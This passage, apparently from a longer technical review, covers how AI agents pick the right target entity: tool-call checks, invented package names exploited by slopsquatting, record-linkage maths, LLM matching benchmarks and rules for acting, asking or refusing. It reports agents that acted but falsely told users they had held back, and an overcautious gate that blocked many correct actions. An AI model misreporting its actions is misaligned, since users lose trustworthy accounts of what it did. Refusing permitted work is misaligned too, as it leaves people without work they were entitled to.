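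Even the exact checks can raise false alarms outside the test. The program check can fail to recognize shortcuts that a user has defined, and the syntax check rejects command fragments. The checker also doesn't look up the files a command will affect. If both folders exist, `rm -r reports_2025` and `rm -r reports_2026` will each pass.

Checks on the tools themselves can be stricter because an agent's harness has a complete list of them. In *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents*, Iyer treats any tool missing from that list as nonexistent, which is what "closed-world" means. Iyer's resolver first looks up the tool's name. It then rejects the call if it includes an argument the tool does not declare, omits a required argument or gives a value of the wrong type.

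Iyer tried to provoke ten models into making bad calls and recorded 322. When the models had to write calls as plain text, 34 calls named invented tools. When the model provider's software enforced the tool descriptions, only three did. The resolver rejects all 322 bad calls and no well-formed ones, but Iyer points out that these results follow from the definitions. A well-formed call is one that fits the list, and the resolver admits exactly those calls, so the results don't show how often it would block a useful call in practice.

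A test of 400 scripted calls, each naming one tool but using another's arguments, is more informative. The resolver let 61 through because their arguments also fit the named tool. It would let a refund for order 84213 through for the same reason, since it checks an identifier's type but not whether the identifier belongs to a record.

Iyer also tested less strict designs. One accepted any tool name within one character of a real name, as a spelling corrector might, and it matched a third of the invented tools to real ones. Correcting identifiers this way is risky because it can turn a clean failure into an action on the wrong target.

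### Missing from the list

All these checks need a list of what exists, and some targets, such as outside email addresses, are not on any list the program can read. The program can check an address's format and whether its domain accepts mail, but generally only the recipient's mail system can confirm that the mailbox exists. A company could require every address to be in its contacts, but this would block the first message to every new customer. Warning users when an address is not in the contacts is more practical, though many of the warnings will be about correct addresses.

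Lists can also be incomplete or out of date. A staff directory that updates overnight will not include somebody who joined this morning, and may still include somebody who left yesterday. Checking against it would raise a false alarm about the new employee and could let through an action wrongly aimed at the former one.

Sometimes a target exists but is listed under another name. For example, Python programmers install the package `opencv-python` but import it as `cv2`. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) built a checker for package names and found that such mismatches caused most of its mistakes. They added a table of 24 known pairs. Such a table can be maintained for common packages, but not for every package anyone might use.

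Actions that create things need a different check, because a new file's path should not exist yet and a later step may depend on that file. *StateMirror*'s false alarms came mainly from files that did not exist at the time of the check but would have existed by the time the action needed them. *Prefix Executability* (2026) describes a checker that reads an agent's whole plan and accounts for what earlier steps would produce or change. It can accept a step that edits a file created two steps before, but it has to assume that the earlier step will succeed.

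### Invented package names

An existence check catches a made-up name only if nothing exists under that name, which isn't guaranteed when anyone can register one. Python's package registry, PyPI, and its JavaScript counterpart, npm, let almost anybody publish a package under an unused name. In an attack called slopsquatting, someone finds out which package names models tend to invent, registers one and waits for an agent to install the package.

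The most recent figures come from the November 2026 revision of *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). Churilov gave about 40,000 programming questions to each of five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, then checked the packages they named against both registries. The share of packages that did not exist when the model named them ranged from 3.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.0% for GPT-5.4-mini. In the earlier study that Churilov repeated, commercial models from 2023 and 2024 averaged 5.2%, and open models 21.7%. Churilov's models answered without looking anything up, so agents that search the registries first may do better.

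All five models invented the same 104 names. An attacker who registered one of them could reach users of several companies' models. However, some are unavailable because the registries reserve them.

Churilov also found that 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%) had been registered after about six months. At least one of those packages contained malware. At least 23 other names that the models suggested had previously hosted malware, which the registries had removed. An existence check would still have caught almost all the invented names, but attackers choose which names to register and have good reason to pick popular ones.

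Raj and Sahu's results look much worse for existence checks. Their checker raised 179 flags, half for packages already on PyPI. Those flags covered only 36 different names, since the models repeated some. The difference comes mainly from what the two studies count. Churilov counts only names that did not exist when the model wrote them, while Raj and Sahu also flag existing packages that look suspicious. Most of Raj and Sahu's data also comes from a small 2024 model, often with prompts designed to provoke mistakes. Some of the flagged packages are harmless, including one that may belong to Mozilla.

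Many of these existing packages are a problem even if nobody registered them maliciously. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up `tabula`, one of Raj and Sahu's examples. A model might suggest it for extracting tables from PDF files, but the package that does this is `tabula-py`. `tabula` formats text tables and has not had a new release since 2012. If an agent installs `tabula` to extract tables from a PDF, the existence check passes even though the agent has taken a wrong-entity action.

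Schipper also looked up the 34 package names that his own coding agents had tried to install in a month. Only one was missing from the registries, a package he had written himself and kept on his computer. An early version of his script had mistakenly picked up the ordinary words `installation`, `both` and `binaries` as package names, and all three were registered. Millions of names are in use, so a short, plausible name is likely to match an existing package, just as a wrong order number at the shop is likely to match an existing order.

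Attackers have started to exploit models' tendency to invent package names. *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that one campaign published nearly 800 malicious npm packages in 48 hours, under plausible names of the kind models invent. Invented names can also spread from one agent to another. According to the security company Aikido, the name `react-codeshift`, a blend of two real package names, first appeared in a set of 47 AI-written instruction files for agents. An Aikido researcher registered the name in January 2026, before an attacker could, and found that agents were trying to run the package.

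Raj and Sahu trained a classifier to catch packages that exist but look wrong, using details such as the number of maintainers and whether the package links to a GitHub page. The classifier relied mostly on these two details, and a hand-written rule based on two features worked equally well. Such rules may catch abandoned packages, but an attacker can easily add a link and a second maintainer.

A company can get more protection by checking names against its own list of approved packages, which strangers cannot add to. Somebody has to review each new package before an agent can use it. The list would stop `react-codeshift`, and also `tabula` unless another team had already asked for it.

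## Matching a name or description to the right record

Checking that a target exists does not show which of two real colleagues the user meant. An agent can try to settle this with entity resolution, which compares what the user said with stored records, for example to match "Alex" to a staff number. Statisticians developed the main methods from the 1940s onwards, under the name record linkage, to connect records of the same person in different files. Businesses now use them to find duplicate customer records, and banks use them to check customers against sanctions lists.

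### From a name to a record

Suppose an employee at a company with 10,000 staff asks an agent to email "Alex in Finance". A matching system would usually go through five steps:

1. Normalise the data. The program puts names in lower case, removes punctuation and writes every date the same way, so that differences in formatting do not look like differences between people.
2. Fetch candidates. Comparing two files of a million records in full would take a trillion comparisons, so programs compare only records that share something, such as a surname or postcode. Engineers call this blocking. For an agent, a directory search does the same job.
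3. Compare fields. The program compares name with name and department with department. It may require them to be identical or measure how similar they are.
4. Combine the comparisons into a score for each candidate.
5. Sort the candidates. High scores count as matches and low scores as non-matches, and a person reviews the ones in between.

Spelling similarity can mislead in the third step. On a common measure that runs from 0 to 1, "Robert" and "Roberta" score 0.97, although they are probably two people, while "Robert" and "Bob" score only 0.50 (Dasanaike, 2026, *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research*). A list of nicknames lets the program match Bob to Robert, but separating Robert from Roberta requires comparing other fields and choosing how much each one should count.

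### The Fellegi–Sunter model

Fellegi and Sunter (1969), in *A Theory for Record Linkage*, showed how to weigh the fields. Their model uses two probabilities for each one:

- *m* is the probability that the field agrees when both records refer to the same entity. It is below 1 because people mistype, change their names and leave entries out of date.
- *u* is the probability that the field agrees when the records refer to different entities. It is high for common values and low for rare ones.

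If a field agrees, the odds of a match are multiplied by *m*/*u*. If it disagrees, they are multiplied by (1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*). Programs usually take logarithms, so that they can add the results instead of multiplying them:

agreement weight = log₂(*m*/*u*)

disagreement weight = log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*))

With logarithms to base 2, each extra point doubles the odds.

The calculation starts from the prior odds, which are the odds of a match before any comparison. If the employee means one of 10,000 people and nothing yet favours any of them, the prior odds for each record are 1 to 9,999. The table shows the calculation for one record, using made-up values of *m* and *u*.

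| Evidence | *m* | *u* | *m*/*u* | Weight | Odds so far | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| First name agrees | 0.95 | 0.005 | 190 | 7.6 | 0.019 | 0.02 |
| Department agrees | 0.9 | 0.05 | 18 | 4.2 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| Recent email thread with the employee | 0.8 | 0.002 | 400 | 8.6 | 137 | 0.99 |

The probability is only 0.25, even with the right name and department, because other employees probably match both. If one person in 200 is called Alex, the company has about 50 others, and two or three of them probably work in Finance. The email thread raises the probability so much because the employee has exchanged messages with very few people. Without a thread, the odds would fall about fivefold and the probability would drop to 0.06.

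A rare name is stronger evidence of a match. If only one person in 10,000 were named Ottoline, "Ottoline in Finance" would reach 0.94 without any email thread.

A program can estimate *m* and *u* from pairs that people have already matched. It can also estimate them from unmatched data by repeatedly guessing which pairs match and recalculating the probabilities from those guesses. Two widely used programs, fastLink and Splink, work this way. An agent that can search the whole directory can skip some of this estimation. If it finds exactly two Alexes in Finance, it can use that count.

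The model then sorts candidates using two thresholds. Fellegi and Sunter proved that, for chosen limits on false matches and missed matches, this method leaves the fewest cases for a person to review. Suppose the company accepts a match at a probability of 0.95 or higher and rejects one below 0.05. This Alex would go to a person for review if the model had only the name and department, but the email thread would make the match automatic. An agent may also need the top candidate to be clearly more probable than the next one before it acts.

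### When evidence overlaps

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the fields are independent, both among records that match and among records that don't. For example, among records of other people, those that agree on department must be no more likely than the rest to agree on any other field.

The example breaks this assumption if the employee also works in Finance. The *u* of 0.002 means the employee has recent threads with about 20 people. If all 20 are among the 500 people in Finance, the share within that department is 4% rather than 0.2%. The thread then multiplies the odds by 20, not 400, and the final probability falls to 0.87. An agent that trusted the original figure would be wrong in about one in eight such cases, rather than the one in 140 which that figure implies.

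Counting the same fact twice causes a similar error. Many companies build email addresses from names, so an Alex will usually have an address that starts with "alex". If the program treats the address as separate evidence with the same ratio of 190, it raises the probability from 0.25 to 0.98 with no new information. The designer can drop one of the fields or estimate how often both agree at once.

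### How well language models match records

A language model can compare two records without a separate weight for each field. It can also use facts that a spelling comparison does not, such as that Bob is short for Robert.

*OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) compares language models with an older matcher that scores pairs of records on 18 features, such as similar names and matching ID numbers. OpenSanctions, which combines sanctions lists and other public records, had used this matcher in its own work. The tests were drawn from 755,540 pairs of records about people, companies, ships and official positions. The table shows results for models given instructions but no examples. Its last two columns are calculated from the paper's error rates.

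| Matcher | F1 | Non-matching pairs accepted | True matches missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older matcher | 0.913 | 62% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.941 | 37% | 1.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.978 | 13% | 0.7% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0.985 | 6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-4o | 0.990 | 4% | 0.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.955 | 3% | 8.0% |

F1 makes the older matcher look better than it would be for an agent. More than three-quarters of the pairs are true matches, so a program that accepted every pair would have an F1 of 0.870. The older matcher accepted most of the non-matching pairs because OpenSanctions had set its threshold low, leaving analysts to remove the false matches. An agent that acted on its output without an analyst's review would often reach the wrong person. In one case, the matcher gave a score of 0.98 to two men on a Pakistani government list who had the same name but different ID numbers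 and fathers.

Claude Opus 4.5 had a lower F1 than GPT-4o but accepted slightly fewer false matches. That may suit an agent better, since it can search again or ask a question after a missed match, while a false match can lead it to act on the wrong entity.

The non-matching pairs are harder than random ones because a search had already removed records with little in common. About a third of all pairs are matches that software added automatically. These added matches raise every matcher's F1 but do not affect the share of non-matching pairs it accepts.

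Near-duplicates are difficult even for models trained to match records. In *Beyond Scale and Generation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen3 models on nine datasets of products, books, films and publications. Their best design averaged an F1 of 0.877, compared with 0.820 for GPT-4.1 mini with no extra training and 0.732 for Ditto, an older matcher based on a smaller language model.

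One product dataset came in two versions, with different shares of hard cases, such as different products with very similar descriptions. Raising that share from 20% to 80% lowered the scores as follows:

| Matcher | F1 with 20% hard cases | F1 with 80% hard cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ditto | 0.764 | 0.579 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.873 | 0.822 |
| Qwen3 8B, trained to answer yes or no | 0.889 | 0.839 |

A larger model did not always help. In a film dataset, two records with the same title almost always referred to the same film in the training data, but much less often in the test data. For example, two films called *From Time to Time* had the same director but different years and running times. In one design, the smallest model had a precision of 0.969 on this test, while the largest had 0.764 because it relied more on the title. When Zhang, Li and colleagues spread the same-title pairs evenly between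 the training and test data, models of every size scored about 0.98. An agent could similarly mistake two files with the same title for one file if most of the titles it has seen were unique.

On clean data, the older methods are still competitive. Dasanaike matched voters who had moved house to a list of a million people in North Carolina, using only names and birth years. Two older programs, fastLink and Splink, linked nearly every voter correctly, as did two newer methods based on language models. The older programs also handled misspellings and missing middle names well, but did much worse when the first name and surname were swapped.

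### Splitting the work between rules and models

Rules and language models make different mistakes, so a system may need both. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested them on a routine task at banks. When a customer's name resembles one on a sanctions list, an analyst has to decide whether the customer could be the listed person. Of the 12,200 synthetic customers in the test, 1,200 represented people who were on a list.

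Huyut's rule compared dates of birth, so it could not clear a customer who had the same birthday as a listed person but a different surname. It sent 298 innocent customers for further investigation, while three language models each sent between 7 and 206. However, the models wrongly cleared between 1.6% and 2.2% of the listed people, while the rule cleared none. These figures exclude 21 customers whose dates Huyut's software generated incorrectly. When those customers were included, the models appeared about as safe as the rule.

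Each model had its own weakness. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash treated small date differences as conflicts, despite instructions to ignore them. Gemma 4 31B often mistook reordered or mistyped names for different names. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next usually described the evidence correctly and then cleared the customer anyway, so a reviewer who read only its explanation would have missed the error. Huyut suggests using a rule for the dates and a model for the names, but has not tested the combination.

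### Confidence and cost

The thresholds for accepting and reviewing matches work only if the scores are reliable. If a matcher is well calibrated, about 80% of the pairs it scores at about 0.8 really match. Kamsteeg, Cardenas-Cartagena and colleagues measured this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Model-Based Entity Matching* (2025) for RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019 that they had trained to match records. Across six datasets, the average gap between its scores and the true rate of matches ranged from 0.4 to 5.5 percentage points.

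These averages look good partly because RoBERTa gave most pairs a score very close to 0 or 1. In the worst range of scores on one product dataset, the gap was 93 points. Such ranges contain few pairs, so they barely affect the average, but they may include the doubtful cases that a review threshold is meant to catch. Rescaling the scores reduced the average gap by up to 24%. Newer models that answer in text often give no score, so designers would have to get one another way and test it separately.

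Which matcher is cheapest depends on how many pairs need matching. In *Entity Resolution in Practice*, Pavani, Aluri and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built at Walmart, in which a leading language model labels example pairs and a much smaller matcher is trained on those labels. The language model cost about $450 per million pairs and took about two seconds per pair, while the small matcher cost $12 per million.

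For a single small job, training a matcher can cost more than it saves. *In-context Clustering-based Entity Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) reports a cost of $0.15 to group one dataset with a language model, compared with about $260 for each of two older matchers that needed training.

An agent usually has only a few candidates to compare. At the price Pavani and colleagues paid, checking 20 of them would cost about one cent. Delay is a bigger problem, since 20 checks would take about 40 seconds unless they ran at the same time.

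### Resolving a reference in order to act

The benchmarks mostly compare two records that each contain several details, but an agent may have only one word to match. Pavani and colleagues found that sparse records cause false matches because they contain nothing that could disagree with another record. A bare "Alex" is an extreme case, since it fits every Alex in the company. A model's score on full records is therefore a poor guide to how often an agent with only a name will choose the right record.

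The agent can make up for some of this with context. The user's team, calendar and recent emails may distinguish between records with the same name. The right match can also depend on when the user asks. "My manager" can refer to someone else after a reorganisation, and "the invoice" often means the latest one.

*Time and Space* (Cheng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) proposes that personal agents distinguish three times: when an event happened, the period when a fact was true, and when the agent learned about it. An agent that stored only the last might read an email about a new manager one week and an old organisation chart the next. The chart would look more recent, so the agent might write to the former manager.

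Mistakes are also harder to correct once an agent has acted. OpenSanctions logs every decision its analysts make about a match, and they can revisit a decision when new evidence arrives. An agent that has emailed a salary list to the wrong Alex cannot fix the problem by correcting its records.

Cheng and colleagues use the word "mom" to show why an agent should not choose too early. Their imagined user uses it for both a mother and a mother-in-law. The agent has four pieces of information:

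- a family chat that mentions "mom"
- a bank transfer to somebody's legal name, with the memo "mom living expenses"
- a wedding photograph with the mother-in-law's name written on the back
- a hospital form that names a patient and the person who came with her.

If the agent has to pick one woman as soon as it reads the word, it may attach the payment or the hospital visit to the wrong person. Once the agent stores that link, nothing distinguishes it from a correct one. Later searches will return it as a fact, and the agent may use it as evidence for further links.

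The proposed solution is to store a candidate set containing both women, with the evidence for each. The bank transfer suggests that the payee is one of the two, but the user might pay living expenses for either. In the Fellegi–Sunter model, evidence that fits both candidates equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it doesn't change their relative odds. The agent narrows the set only when it gets evidence that distinguishes them, such as an answer from the user or a document stating that the patient is the user's mother.

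An agent that keeps both candidates can sometimes proceed without asking the user which one they mean. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the agent work out its answer for each candidate and ask only if the answers differ. The same idea could apply to actions. "Keep Saturday evening free for dinner with Mom" leads to the same calendar entry for both women, but for "Text Mom that I've landed", the agent needs to know which phone number to use.

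Two ambiguous mentions with three candidates each produce nine combinations, and four produce 81, so Cheng and colleagues limit the test to two ambiguous mentions. They have designed this part of their system but have not yet built it, so nobody knows how many questions it would save. They also warn that an agent that asks too often will seem pedantic.

### Duplicate and wrongly merged records

Even a good matcher can fail if the records are wrong. Suppose Alex Chen was a contractor before becoming an employee, and the directory still has both accounts. A matcher that treats the accounts as two people will give each about half the probability. The agent may then ask its user to choose between two entries with the same name, or send the message to an inbox that nobody reads. A matcher that recognises the duplicates can combine their probabilities, but the agent still has to find out which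 account is in use.

Wrongly merged records are more dangerous because they hide an ambiguity. Pavani and colleagues give the example of two restaurants called Sakura Sushi, one in Portland and one in Seattle, and a third record that matches both because it contains only the name. Many programs treat A and C as a match if A matches B and B matches C. Such a program would merge all three records without comparing the Portland restaurant with the Seattle one. An agent asked to book a table would then find one Sakura Sushi with two phone numbers. It would see no second restaurant to ask about, and could easily call the one in the wrong city.

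One false link can connect large groups in this way. In a test on five million records, allowing such chains lowered F1 from 0.667 to 0.002. Pavani and colleagues then changed the program to compare several records from each group directly before merging the groups, and to cancel the merge if any pair conflicted. This restored F1 to 0.667. On a music dataset where the matcher made more mistakes, the same change recovered only about half of the loss.

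They also added fixed rules, such as treating restaurants with different phone numbers as different restaurants, and required higher scores for records with few details. In a restaurant dataset, these two changes raised the share of records grouped with the right entity from 52% to 84%.

Merged profiles can also lead to further errors. *Growing Clusters Lower the Bar* (2026) describes how language models that sort records one at a time add new records more readily to larger groups. An agent's contact profile for "Alex" could grow in the same way if the agent kept adding details from emails about different people.

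### Missing candidates

If the search does not return the right record, no later step can choose it. On a music dataset, Pavani and colleagues found that a single search method missed 67 true pairs, and combining several versions of it recovered only 11. The matcher never received the rest, so lowering its threshold for a match could not have recovered them and would only have let in more false matches.

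The database may also lack the right person, for example if the employee means an outside contractor. An agent that always picks the highest-scoring candidate will then email a colleague instead, while one that requires a minimum score can conclude that none of the candidates fits.

Dasanaike tested how matching programs handle missing records by removing the correct record for one voter in five. When each program used a standard cut-off that needed no labelled examples, this was the only benchmark on which fastLink and Splink did better than Dasanaike's own matcher. That matcher uses language models, and it finds the closest candidate before deciding whether to accept it. Good results on lists that always contain the right answer may therefore not carry over to an agent's contacts, where the right person may be missing.

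Names are particularly easy to miss when another language spells them differently. A Turkish bank, for example, may write the Arabic name Abd al-Rahman as Abdurrahman. In Huyut's test, a search based on similar spelling found every listed person whose name was written exactly as on the list, but only 69% of those whose Arabic-origin names had Turkish spellings. Adding a search based on embeddings, which represent text as lists of numbers so that a program can compare meanings, raised this to 74%. For Russian and other names originally in Cyrillic, it raised the figure from 90.5% to 96%, possibly because many of those list entries also included the original spelling.

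Different scripts also cause problems for the comparison. When Dasanaike matched names in languages such as Arabic, Chinese and Russian to their English forms, fastLink and Splink found few of the correct records because the spellings had little in common.

Language models do better, but their performance still depends on the script. Gopal, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave models 601 pairs of names for the same person, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. When asked in Marathi, Qwen2.5-7B recognised 35.1% of the pairs with both names in the Latin alphabet, but only 8.5% with both in Devanagari, the script used for Marathi and Hindi. It still rejected almost all pairs of names belonging to different people.

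Much of the problem was the model's cut-off for accepting a pair as a match. Gopal and colleagues added one fixed number to the model's score for every Devanagari pair, which raised its average accuracy on matching and non-matching pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. A company could make a similar correction using a small set of checked examples in each script, if it has access to the model's scores.

Better transliteration, which rewrites a name in another script, would help an agent find more candidates. But *When Names Cross Scripts* (2026) points out that it cannot establish that two matching names belong to the same person. An agent that recognises Abdurrahman and Abd al-Rahman as the same name may still find two colleagues who share it.

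## Deciding whether to act, ask or refuse

A match score estimates how likely the agent is to have found the right Alex. How high the score needs to be depends on what the agent is about to do. Most people would accept a one-in-ten chance that an assistant opens the wrong file, but few would accept the same chance that it deletes the wrong one. An unsure agent can act anyway, ask the user or leave the task undone, and each option has a drawback.

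### Weighing a question against a mistake

Let *p* be the chance that the binding is wrong, *W* the cost of acting on the wrong entity and *Q* the cost of asking the user. If the user's answer would settle the matter, the agent should act without asking when:

*p* × *W* < *Q*

Equivalently, *p* must be below *Q*/*W*. Suppose, using made-up times, that a question takes half a minute of the employee's time, opening the wrong document wastes one minute, emailing the wrong colleague takes an hour to put right, and deleting the wrong folder means 50 hours of rebuilding. The two chances of error in the table come from the earlier "Alex in Finance" example, where the match score implied one error in 140 before correcting for overlapping evidence and about 13% after.

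| Action | Cost of a mistake | Act if the chance of error is below | Expected cost of acting at 1 in 140 | Expected cost of acting at 13% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a document | 1 minute | 50% | 0.4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Send an email | 1 hour | 0.8% | 26 seconds | 8 minutes |
| Delete a folder | 50 hours | 0.02% (1 in 6,000) | 21 minutes | 6.5 hours |

Whether the estimated chance of error is 1 in 140 or 13%, the agent should open the document without asking and ask before it deletes the folder. It should ask before sending the email if the chance is 13%, but not if it is 1 in 140, because the expected loss from sending it is then slightly less than the 30 seconds a question takes.

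Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, described a version of this rule that includes doing nothing. Horvitz's program LookOut read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then chose the option with the highest expected value. For example, a designer might value the outcomes like this, on a scale from 0 to 1:

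| | User wants the meeting | User doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule it | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 |

With these values, LookOut should do nothing if the probability is below 43%, ask if it is between 43% and 78%, and schedule the meeting if it is above 78%. The thresholds depend on the situation. For example, an unwanted action is more disruptive when the user is concentrating on something else, so LookOut should be surer before it acts.

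Horvitz also recommended doing less when in doubt. If LookOut could not work out the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the rest to the user. An agent that is unsure about Alex could similarly write the email and leave the recipient blank.

Asking helps only if the user knows the answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a rule for handing decisions to an expert. The rule compares the model's expected loss with the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking. If the user would name the wrong folder 1% of the time and the agent would pick the wrong one 0.7% of the time, an agent that simply follows the user's answer will make more mistakes by asking. When neither is reliable enough for a deletion, the agent should refuse. It should also hold off if nobody is there to answer and the task can wait.

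### The confidence and margin rule

Suresh Babu and Indukuri propose a rule that looks at the scores of the two best candidates. Let *s*₁ be the best score and *s*₂ the second best, both between 0 and 1. The agent may act only if:

*s*₁ > τ and *s*₁ − *s*₂ > δ

The threshold τ rules out weak matches, and the margin δ rules out near-ties. With τ at 0.8 and δ at 0.2, the rule gives these results:

| Alex Chen | Alex Kumar | Result |
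|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.40 | Act |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | Ask, because the scores are too close |
| 0.50 | 0.10 | Ask, because the best match is weak |

The margin matters only if the agent scores each candidate separately. If the scores are probabilities that add up to 1, a candidate above 0.8 leaves less than 0.2 for the others, so it leads the runner-up by more than 0.6.

The rule is part of what Suresh Babu and Indukuri call an action gate, which sits between the agent's choice of tool and the tool itself. For "email Alex the launch document", it would work like this:

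1. The agent proposes to use `send_email`.
2. The gate looks up which entities that tool needs. An email must have a recipient, while a thread and an attachment are optional.
3. It finds the references in the request, "Alex" and "the launch document".
4. It fetches every plausible candidate for each reference, because dropping one too early could hide an ambiguity.
5. It scores the candidates, applies the two tests to the best one and records the evidence for the choice.
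6. If a reference fails, the gate asks the user about it and stops. If both pass and the email has a recipient, the gate lets the call run.

The formula uses the same τ for every action, but under the cost rule τ would vary with the stakes. With the costs above, it would be 50% for opening a document, 99.2% for sending an email and 99.98% for a deletion.

### Testing the gate

Suresh Babu and Indukuri tested the gate on 60 invented tasks involving email, calendars, documents, customer records and issue trackers. They ran each task with six methods and five models: Llama 3.3 70B, two Amazon Nova models, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus. There were 1,800 runs in total, 300 for each method.

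Of the six methods, four had no gate. The direct method gave the model the request, the data and the tools. Another hid tools unrelated to the request, a third hid tools not needed for the next step, and the fourth gave the model a list of matching entities. The other two methods had a gate, and one of them also required the model to record evidence for each binding.

| Method | Task completed correctly | Action on the wrong entity | No action |
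|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Only related tools | 75.0% | 24.0% | 1.0% |
| Only tools for the next step | 74.3% | 25.7% | 0.0% |
| List of candidates | 74.0% | 26.0% | 0.0% |
| Confidence gate | 31.7% | 0.0% | 68.3% |
| Gate with recorded evidence | 26.0% | 0.0% | 74.0% |

No run used the wrong tool, so every failure without a gate came from the choice of entity. The failures were concentrated in a few kinds of task:

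| Kind of task | Wrong-entity rate without a gate |
|---|---|
| No unique target (true ambiguity) | 92–100% |
| Target depends on time, such as one of several meetings | 90–100% |
| People or things with similar names | 20% |
| Same name in several systems | 20% |
| Document versions, customer accounts, near-duplicates and unambiguous requests | 0% |

In the time-related tasks, models often moved an internal meeting about the launch when the user meant the launch event. A better model could have identified the right event from the data. In the truly ambiguous tasks, such as "delete the old launch plan" when there are several old plans, even a perfect model would have to ask which one the user meant.

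Giving the model a list of candidates made no difference. A list shows that there are two Alexes but doesn't stop the model from picking one. The direct method had already given the model the data about these entities, so retrieval might still help an agent that starts without it.

The fall in the wrong-action rate from 26.0% to 0.0% overstates what the gate achieved, because agents without a gate had to act. Any action on a truly ambiguous task counted as wrong, so the direct method was bound to fail on those tasks. Judging from the scores, five of the 60 tasks were truly ambiguous, and they account for 25 of the direct method's 78 wrong actions. The experiment lacked the obvious comparison, an agent with no gate that was free to ask.

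The gate was also very cautious. Compared with the direct method, it reduced wrong actions by 26.0 percentage points but also reduced correct completions by 42.3 points, losing about 1.6 correct actions for each wrong one avoided. It held back 205 actions, at least 127 of which the direct method had got right. As a check on the direct method's actions, the gate had a recall of 100%, a precision of at most 38% and a false-alarm rate of at least 57%.

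Suresh Babu and Indukuri report that the gate produced no unnecessary questions, but they counted a question as unnecessary only if they had labelled the task unambiguous. So they did not count a question about two versions of a document, even though agents without a gate always picked the right version.

Asking a question is better than failing a task, since the user can answer it. The test ended when the agent asked, so nobody knows how many tasks the answers would have saved. If users always answered correctly, the agent would have to ask about 2.6 questions for each mistake the gate prevented. At half a minute per question, that is worthwhile for sending emails and deleting things, but not for opening documents.

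The balance would be worse in everyday use if mistakes are rarer there. If only 1% of proposed actions had the wrong target and the false-alarm rate stayed at 57%, the agent would ask about 58 questions for each mistake the gate prevented. Answering them would take 29 minutes, still less than the hour needed to repair the damage from a wrong email, but the agent would question more than half of all requests. A less cautious gate might do better. It is hard to tell from the experiment where to set τ and δ, because Suresh Babu and Indukuri implemented the rule through instructions to the model, without a separately calibrated score.

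### Whether agents notice ambiguity

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested coding agents that were free to ask questions. They gave the agents 69 kinds of maintenance task, such as deleting old branches of a project. They wrote 32 versions of each request and kept everything else the same. The clearest versions named the target exactly, while the vaguest used phrases like "the old one" that could refer to several things.

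| | Target named exactly | Vaguest target |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acted | 70.9% | 59.5% |
| Wrong target, among runs where it acted | 9.6% | 75.1% |
| Right target and no excessive changes, among runs where it acted | 67.9% | 8.6% |

Vague requests made the agents only slightly less likely to act, and most of the resulting actions hit the wrong target. The stakes made even less difference, with agents acting in 65.5% of runs for requests about contained systems and 64.0% for those about shared or live ones. Under the cost rule, they should have been much more careful with shared or live systems.

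How often agents asked depended on the model and the harness. DeepSeek-v4 asked in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38.3% with one harness and 44.5% with another. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or a trial run without asking. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool. They tested small or older models, so newer ones may behave differently.

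In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) also found large differences between harnesses. They ran five models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and GLM-5.3, in four harnesses on 48 tasks with missing or unclear details. The average rate of asking was between 8.5% and 10.7% in three harnesses and 26.6% in the fourth, NullClaw.

The agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when their instructions were complete, but in only 27.8% when it was unclear which entities or sources to use. Asking more questions would probably help, but the agents asked too rarely to recover most of that loss. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to the questions the agents did ask would have raised the success rate to only 34.4%.

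An agent also has to avoid asking when the request is clear. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 263 pairs of nearly identical tasks. In each pair, the agent should complete one task and refuse or ask a question in the other. A pair counted only if the agent got both tasks right, so an agent that always acted or always refused would score zero. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5%. On pairs involving an ambiguous action, scores ranged from 19.2% for GPT-4o to 53.3% for GLM-5.

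The agents in this test were no more careful when their actions would change something. On tasks where they should have held back, a judge model classed 63.0% of responses as refusals or questions when the task would change data and 62.0% when it only asked for information. Liu and colleagues also recorded 115 runs in which the agent went ahead but told the user it had held back, so a designer has to check what an agent did as well as what it wrote.

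### What to ask

The cost rule assumes that one question settles the matter, but some questions are much more useful than others. Suppose there are three Alexes, with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and emailing the wrong one costs an hour. If the agent picks the most likely one, the expected cost is 30 minutes. Its options for a single question are:

- "Do you mean Alex Chen?" Half the time the answer is yes and the problem is solved. Otherwise, the agent chooses between the other two and is wrong 40% of the time. The expected cost falls to 12 minutes, so the question is worth 18.
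- "Which Alex do you mean: Chen, Kumar or Novak?" The answer settles the matter, so the question is worth 30 minutes.
- "Is this about the launch?" If all three work on the launch, the answer changes nothing and the question is worth zero.

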